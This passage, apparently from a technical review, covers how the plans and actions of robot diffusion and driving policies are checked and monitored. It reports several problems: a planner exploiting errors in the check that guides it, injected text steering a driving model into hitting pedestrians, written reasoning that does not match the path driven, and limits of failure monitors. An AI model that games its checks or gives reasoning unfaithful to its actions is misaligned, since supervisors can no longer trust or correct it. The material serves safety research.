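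But a planner guided by the check can exploit the check's errors. When Lee and colleagues gave the planner a larger budget in the maze, it began to exploit errors in the gap predictor, and its performance fell. A penalty on erratic maps reduced the problem. Passing a check is weaker evidence if the planner has optimized the plan to pass it, so a supervisor would do well to keep one check out of the planning loop.

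### Screening the first steps

Self-supervised action gating (SAGE), which Lu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, tests only the start of each plan. It learns from recorded trajectories without using rewards. An encoder network converts each state into a compact list of numbers, $z$. A second network, $f$, predicts the next $z$ from the current $z$ and the action. Training penalizes $f$ if its predictions stay accurate when the actions are shuffled, which discourages it from ignoring the actions.

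At each decision, SAGE does the following:

1. Draw many candidate plans from the diffusion planner.
2. For each plan, compute the average prediction error over its first $K$ steps, $E = \frac1K\sum_k \lVert f(z_k,a_k) - z_{k+1}\rVert_1$. Lu and colleagues call this the energy and set $K$ to 10.
3. Discard the 20% of plans with the highest energy.
4. Among the rest, choose the plan with the highest value of $J - 0.1E$, where $J$ is the usual predicted return.
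5. Execute its first action and start again.

Lu and colleagues tested the energy by shuffling the actions in a short stretch of a real recording. The energy was higher for a shuffled step than for an unshuffled one 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. Simpler models of the robot's motion averaged 88%.

Adding SAGE to a strong planner that selects among unguided samples raised its average score over 18 tasks from 95.6 to 97.7 and increased its computing time by 6.8%. The kitchen tasks improved most, from 81.8 to 85.6. In simple mazes, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Checking 20 or more steps could lower performance because prediction errors accumulate, so the method provides little information about the later part of a plan.

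On the walking tasks, SAGE averaged 84.4 and restoration-gap guidance averaged 81.2. But the planner SAGE uses already scored 82.9 without it, so the difference doesn't show that SAGE is the better check.

SAGE also ranks plans against each other instead of judging whether any is good enough. If all 50 candidates were faulty, 40 would still pass the screening and the robot would execute one of them. An engineer would have to set an absolute limit on the energy to stop the robot in that case.

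Both checks measure whether a plan is feasible or familiar, not whether anyone would want it. A smooth, ordinary reach for the drain cleaner would pass both. The restoration gap could be lower for a common mistake than for a correct but unusual movement. These checks make a displayed plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, but that helps a supervisor only if a person or another system then examines what the plan would result in.

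### Written reasoning

Some recent models describe their decision in words before they generate a movement. The best-known example with a flow-matching decoder is Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. Alpamayo writes a sentence that links a maneuver to its cause, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and then generates a path about six seconds long. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that this text makes decisions easier to interpret and could allow safety checks during driving, and reports that RL raised the consistency between text and action by 37%. NVIDIA (2026) extended the approach to robot navigation in December.

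However, the design does not force the path to depend on the text. The decoder can access the language model's stored representation of everything it has processed, including the camera images (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026), so it could generate the path from the images without using the text.

#### Replacing the text

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator by replacing a model's text while leaving its other inputs alone. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the replacement procedure did not affect the driving. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo-1.5 travel 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds.

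They then put obstacles on the road and kept inserting a claim that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Text explains the driving better if it influences the driving, but then a mistake in the text can cause a crash.

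ORION, a driving model with a different kind of planner, also responded to its text, but not to its meaning. One passage shortened its predicted path by an average of 0.437 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 meters, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 meters. Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. Text and driving can agree because both respond to the same images, so agreement alone doesn't show that one explains the other.

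In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited Alpamayo's text on recordings of real driving. The table shows how far each edit moved the planned path on average, beyond the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, the last row gives the full effect of removing the images.

| Change | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
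|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.219 m | 0.005 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.027 m | 0.098 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.070 m | 0.475 m |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.101 m | 0.600 m |
| Rewrite the decision to contradict the original | 0.483 m | 0.639 m |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path without its text, but contrary text did change the path. The model can apparently plan from the images alone and still respond to text that conflicts with them. The strongest edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 meters, which could put a car partly in the next lane. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between text and path weak because this edit had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but blanking every camera is a drastic comparison.

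Both studies found that the meaning of the text influences Alpamayo-1.5, and they differ mainly on how much. Nguyen and colleagues expect their simulator to exaggerate the effect because its images are unlike those in Alpamayo's training data. Both studies also found a more consistent effect in Alpamayo-1.5 than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had no RL training. RL may have strengthened the effect, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and was trained on more data.

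A supervisor would also want the unedited text to describe what the car is about to do. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, but the path ended on that side in only 71. The measure may account for some of the mismatches, because a car that moves right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. Even so, AutoVLA, which generates its path as a series of tokens instead of by diffusion, matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset.

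#### Consistency as a training target

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. When they compared versions of Alpamayo before and after RL on 200 scenes, the paths often improved even where the reasoning did not.

Foutter and colleagues trained a separate driving model with a critic that checks five links, including whether the text fits the scene and whether the path fits the text. When trained only for path accuracy, 43.4% of the model's outputs passed every check. Adding the critic raised this to 61.4% but made the paths slightly less accurate. They acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text.

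Another test used an image model to add sudden hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to ordinary driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, for matching reasons, in only 4.6%. The figure for the model trained with the critic was 7.6%. That is about five of the 66 scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo-1.5, and the edited images were unfamiliar to every model.

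#### Text in robot arms

There is less evidence for robot arms. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that does not generate its actions by diffusion. The actions were sensitive to changes in object names but not to changes in spatial terms or the order of steps. If the same holds for other models, a supervisor could learn something from text that names the wrong bottle, but much less from text that puts the steps in the wrong order. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that training on examples of reasoning cannot by itself guarantee that the text influences the action.

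Other methods try to catch a mismatch before the arm moves. *Do What You Say* (2025) checks whether the outcome of the proposed actions would fit the written plan. The system in *When Reasoning Helps Action* predicts from the unfinished text whether the reasoning will be correct, and steers it if necessary. Either could help when the robot would otherwise carry out a correct plan badly, but the written plan still has to be one that a person would accept.

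### Predicted video

Depending on their design, world action models can show a supervisor images of the future instead of a sentence. According to *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), some generate a video and then work out actions that would produce it, while others generate video and actions jointly. Still others use only the internal features of a video network, or learn to predict video in training but needn't do so when controlling the robot. *GlanceWAM* (2026) notes that some methods generate the images from actions the policy has already chosen. Those images may be an accurate forecast, but they didn't influence the choice of actions.

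Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, tested whether the predicted future affects the action. They altered only the predicted future inside two models that generate video and actions together. Mixing noise into it at up to half strength changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success.

Reversing the order of the two predicted future segments had a larger effect. On tasks like those in training, it changed the actions by about 2% and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. On tasks with altered camera views, lighting or layouts, it changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered the success rate by 24 to 32 points.

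The predicted future therefore influences the action, but apparently more through the order of events than through exact visual detail. This is a problem for a supervisor, who mostly wants to know about content, such as which drawer will open. But adding noise only degrades the predicted video. Tang and colleagues did not replace it with a clear video of a different drawer opening, so their results don't show whether the arm would have followed the new video.

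The pictures do contain some information about outcomes. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) describes a simple readout that ranked candidate actions from the model's imagined future. Across 11 test conditions, its rankings correlated with the actual results at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.01 for the model's own value estimate. The same readout reached only 0.15 when applied to the real future, so the imagined future was about as informative as the real one over that short period. A correlation of 0.19 is still too weak for a supervisor to rely on when approving a single action. Guo and colleagues found that predicted videos can also be too optimistic.

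Engineers have a practical reason to remove the predicted video, because generating it takes much more computation than generating actions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains on video prediction but skips it when the robot runs, and performs about as well as versions that generate the video. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) argues that the evidence for skipping the video comes from conditions like those in training. In *GlanceWAM*, occasionally generating images of the future improved results on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%. If predicted video mainly helps in unfamiliar conditions, a company that tests only on familiar tasks could remove it without noticing that the robot performs worse in unfamiliar ones.

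A predicted video can be useful even if the action doesn't depend on it, because a program can compare it with what the cameras record next. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses this comparison to decide whether the robot should continue its current actions or replan.

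## Detecting failures while the robot is running

Once the robot is moving, a monitor can use new evidence from the actions the policy keeps generating and what the cameras show afterward. Most monitors reduce each moment to a single number and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Diffusion and flow-matching policies allow some unusual choices for this number, such as a comparison of action chunks that overlap in time, or the policy's training loss computed while the robot works.

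### Disagreement between successive chunks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) introduces a monitor named Sentinel. A typical diffusion policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and executes 8 before it generates the next chunk, so the last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the robot is on course, the overlapping predictions should be similar.

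Comparing one sampled chunk with another would cause false alarms, because the policy may draw a different but equally good route each time. Sentinel instead draws a batch of chunks at every decision and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old and new batches over the moments they share. It then adds up the distances since the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_j D(\text{old batch}_j,\ \text{new batch}_j).$$

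The sum grows after a sudden change of course or when the robot jitters slightly for a long time. It triggers an alarm if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the final sums from a set of successful runs.

Sentinel also checks whether the robot is failing by prompting a general vision-language model with the video so far and a description of the task. The table shows results from a simulation in which two mobile robots close a box of unfamiliar size, and from 20 runs in which a real robot pushes a chair.

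| Test and monitor | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, chunk disagreement | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Box, GPT-4o watching video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Box, both | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Box, denoising loss (explained below) | 100% | 6% | 14.5 s |
| Box, spread of samples at one moment | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s |
| Chair, chunk disagreement | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
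| Chair, GPT-4o watching video | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Chair, both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The spread of the samples at a single moment was a poor warning of failure, because a policy can have several good options. Changes from one decision to the next were a much better warning. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still uses the same two detectors together.

### A conformal threshold in small numbers

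Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from past scores so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. An engineer who has $M$ successful runs and accepts a false-alarm rate of $\delta$ sorts the final totals from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine successful runs ended with totals of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8, and the engineer accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs. Since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the threshold is the eighth-smallest total, 4.2. If a tenth run succeeds under the same conditions, its total is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 4.2 only in ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 20%. Because the total never decreases, a run that ends below 4.2 was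 below it throughout, so 20% is the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs. With only nine, the formula requires a tenth score, which doesn't exist. The chair test had 10 runs, so the strictest limit it could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and only for successful runs in the same conditions. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures. Agia and colleagues note that guaranteeing that would also require data from failed runs.

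The calibration runs also define what counts as normal. If an engineer counted a run as a success when the robot closed the box but damaged its lids, the monitor might not flag similar damage later. Agia and colleagues removed such runs by hand.

### Denoising loss as a sign of unfamiliar input

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses a policy's training loss to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. After the policy generates an action chunk, the method computes that loss for the chunk and the current observation, averaged over fresh noise samples.

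This method is similar to the restoration gap for plans, but it checks actions against the current observation. The loss tends to be low for situations like those in the demonstrations and high elsewhere. If the demonstrations contain two good routes, the loss should be low for both. An ensemble (a group of separately trained policies) may split between the two routes and so indicate high uncertainty even when every member has picked a good route.

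The threshold is a chosen percentile of the losses on the training data, and the robot asks for help only after the loss exceeds it $K$ moments in a row. If the loss exceeded the threshold independently at 5% of ordinary moments, three given moments in a row would all exceed it by chance once in 8,000 times. Successive moments are similar, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for several high losses also delays the request for help.

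Lee and colleagues tested the denoising loss as a failure detector on three simulated tasks, with diffusion policies that succeeded about half the time. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On average, the denoising loss scored 42.7% higher than disagreement among five policies and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger, which combines such disagreement with a risk estimate learned by RL.

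A similar signal, for which the box test above gives absolute rates, did as well as chunk disagreement. But when the task was to push a T-shaped block, only chunk disagreement had a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged.

### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained separate networks to recognize successful behavior. Their most consistent score comes from a flow model trained to turn observations from demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The model's output tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones, so its squared length serves as the warning score.

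The alarm threshold changes over the run. At each moment it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that, with a chosen probability, a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish. A gripper closing on an object can then score higher than an arm moving through empty space without setting off an alarm.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot folding a towel and wiping up a spill. These averages use the best-performing score in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. On average, the best alarms came before a successful run would have finished.

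Xu and colleagues also tested chunk disagreement, sampling 256 chunks per decision. Computing it took 1.45 seconds each time, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their flow score, although Agia and colleagues had called the computation it requires negligible. In nearly all simulated cases, the alarms from chunk disagreement came after a successful run would normally have ended. The two groups used different tasks, and Xu and colleagues did not test the full Sentinel system because they left out its video reviewer. Still, a delay of more than a second is a serious drawback on a moving arm.

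The flow score was less reliable when the setting changed. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold using familiar scenes, then crumpled the towel or replaced it with a green one, most scores led to false alarms in many successful runs, and sometimes in nearly all of them. Setting the threshold with successful runs from the new scene helped, but a robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen has no such runs yet. Some of the successful runs in the changed scenes were also slow and jerky, so a supervisor might have wanted an alarm anyway.

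### Reading a VLA's internal features

A general-purpose VLA is constantly given new tasks, so a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would raise too many alarms. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses the VLA's last internal layer to predict whether the run will fail. The network is trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks, and its threshold is a time-varying conformal curve like the one above.

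The main measure was the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one; chance would give 50%. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, the two versions averaged 77% and 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. In tests with 13 tasks on a real arm, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. Reading the features adds less than a millisecond per decision.

In simulation, many alarms came early in the run, some possibly before the moment a person judged that the robot had failed. In two examples from the real arm, one alarm came after the policy froze and the other after an object slipped from the gripper. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in two of five sets of experiments. It exceeded the chosen rate in the other three because the new tasks did not match the calibration tasks.

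One simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit, so a failure detector that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score in evaluation. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all runs of a task at the time the shortest one ends.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make this detector more robust to changed conditions. They added clutter to scenes and reworded instructions, reran the policy, and included those runs in both training and calibration. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine thresholds.

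| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The added runs helped each time. But for π0 on the real arm, both detectors had lower F1 scores than a rule that raises an alarm in every run. That rule is unusable in practice, and F1 favors it when most runs fail, but the comparison suggests that the detectors missed many failures at the thresholds tested.

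### The lookup table's distance flag

The lookup-table policy that He and colleagues built for grasping cups has a simpler monitor. The robot switches to a safe fallback if even the stored moment most similar to the current image falls below a similarity threshold, so the monitor can flag an unfamiliar image before the robot acts on it.

The test used seven altered scenes of one cup-grasping task. At a threshold of 0.9, one version flagged all seven. At 0.75, it flagged only two, and in the other five it still retrieved the correct recorded motion. The stricter setting would have stopped the robot at least five times when the table had returned the correct motion. Seven scenes are too few to give reliable detection or false-alarm rates, but the results show that distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not whether the robot will fail.

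### Consistent mistakes

Chunk disagreement can't detect a robot that makes the wrong choice and sticks to it. Agia and colleagues tested this with a simulated task in which two robots cover an object. When the object was outside its usual range of positions, the robots often put the cover in the wrong place without changing course. Chunk disagreement caught only 12% of the failures.

The denoising loss and the distance flag may well share this weakness, because a smooth reach toward the wrong bottle can be a familiar movement in a familiar scene. Reward fine-tuning can make this kind of failure more common. A detector trained on failures could learn to recognize it, but only if someone had labeled similar runs as failures.

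The video reviewer did much better because it had a description of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its answers to several prompts combined, caught 85% of the covering failures with 7% false alarms. GPT-4o, the most reliable model on the box task, raised false alarms in 95% of successful covering runs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But they would still have to notice the wrong choice before it had consequences, and a misplaced cover is easiest to see once it is in the wrong place.

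Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, showed that altered camera images can steer diffusion policies.

### Movement between checks

A monitor that compares chunks can make a new comparison only when the policy generates another chunk. If a robot carries out 10 actions per second and generates a new chunk after every 8, the monitor makes one comparison every 0.8 seconds. An arm moving at half a meter per second travels 40 centimeters in that time.

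Generating chunks more often shortens the gap between checks but can make failures harder to detect. When Agia and colleagues reduced the number of actions executed per chunk from 8 to 4 to 2 on the T-shaped block task, the share of failures caught fell from 95% to 78% to 61%. So little changes in two actions that even a failing policy's successive predictions look alike.

A program can check the denoising loss and the distance flag before the arm moves, because neither needs a second chunk. A separate braking filter measures the surroundings again during the chunk, so unlike the loss and the flag, it can respond to a person who reaches in after that check.

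### Drift across many runs

Some problems appear only across many runs. The maze planner that Nishi and colleagues studied, for example, produced paths that were plausible individually but too long on average. If an engineer had chosen the lengths of the training paths to limit battery use, the robot's average path would be longer than intended, though no single route would look obviously strange.

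The explanation is that small errors move more paths in one direction than in the other. Suppose half of the training paths are short and half are long. If errors turn a short path into a long one with probability $K_{SL}$, and a long path into a short one with probability $K_{LS}$, the share of long paths becomes

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(K_{SL} - K_{LS}).$$

With $K_{SL} = 20\%$ and $K_{LS} = 5\%$, the share of long paths rises from 50% to 57.5%. A monitor that checks one path at a time would miss this shift, because both kinds of path occur in the training data. A supervisor who counted long paths would need about 180 runs before the excess reached two standard errors, a common sign that a difference isn't due to chance.

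Rebalancing the training data fails because the errors keep shifting paths the same way. Nishi and colleagues also gave the planner the desired length as an input. This helped partly, but the path lengths clustered around some values because a requested length also has to fit the start, the goal and the walls.

Their successful fix changes the form in which the network sees the paths:

1. Create a set of codes, which are arrays of numbers of the same shape as the paths, spread evenly through the space of possible arrays.
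2. Use a simple model of diffusion errors to estimate which codes the network is likely to confuse.
3. Assign the training paths to codes so that each neighborhood of easily confused codes contains a balanced mixture of path lengths.
4. Train the diffusion model on the codes. To plan, generate a code and translate it back into a path.

The network still makes errors, but they shorten about as many paths as they lengthen. This remedy reduced the drift far more than the others did, in the maze and in the other systems tested, and kept the quality and variety of the samples.

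To use this fix, an engineer has to know in advance which quantity matters. Balancing path length, for example, wouldn't necessarily prevent a drift toward passing closer to people. The denoising network would also work on codes instead of positions, so engineers would need to adapt any guide or safety constraint written for positions. The fix might therefore help a supervisor but also make the planner harder for them to steer.

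### Compared with monitors for RL policies

RL policies offer other warning signals. Many RL algorithms train a second network to predict future return, and a sudden drop in its estimate could mean something has gone wrong. Another signal is action entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible actions. Engineers can also train several policies and watch for disagreement.

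The experiments above compared some of these signals with the newer ones, but only on generative policies and VLAs. None of the experiments monitored a reactive RL policy.

| Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Denoising loss predicts failure better than ensemble disagreement | Measured on diffusion policies |
| Denoising loss predicts failure better than ThriftyDAgger, which uses an RL-based risk estimate | Measured on diffusion policies |
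| Internal features predict failure better than the entropy of output tokens | Measured on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which don't generate actions by diffusion |
| Diffusion policies are easier to monitor than RL policies | Argued only |
| An RL policy that chooses one action at a time allows earlier intervention | Argued only |
| A return estimate can reveal a confident mistake | Argued only |

On new tasks in *SAFE*, measures based on token probabilities, including entropy, scored between 54% and 62%, while the paper's own detectors scored 77% and 78% on the same two models. Entropy may behave differently in an RL policy, because some RL algorithms reward randomness during training. The policy's entropy then partly reflects how strong that reward was.

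A return estimate could in principle show that a smooth movement is heading toward a bad result, which chunk disagreement can't do. But errors in the reward also affect the estimate. If the reward model scores the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one, the estimate may stay high while the robot opens the wrong drawer. A diffusion policy tuned on reward could use both kinds of signal, but its denoising-loss threshold would need recalibrating because the tuning changes both the network and the actions it generates.

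For a fair comparison, researchers would train a diffusion policy and an RL policy to similar success rates on the same tasks, set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, and measure how many failures each monitor catches in time to stop the arm.
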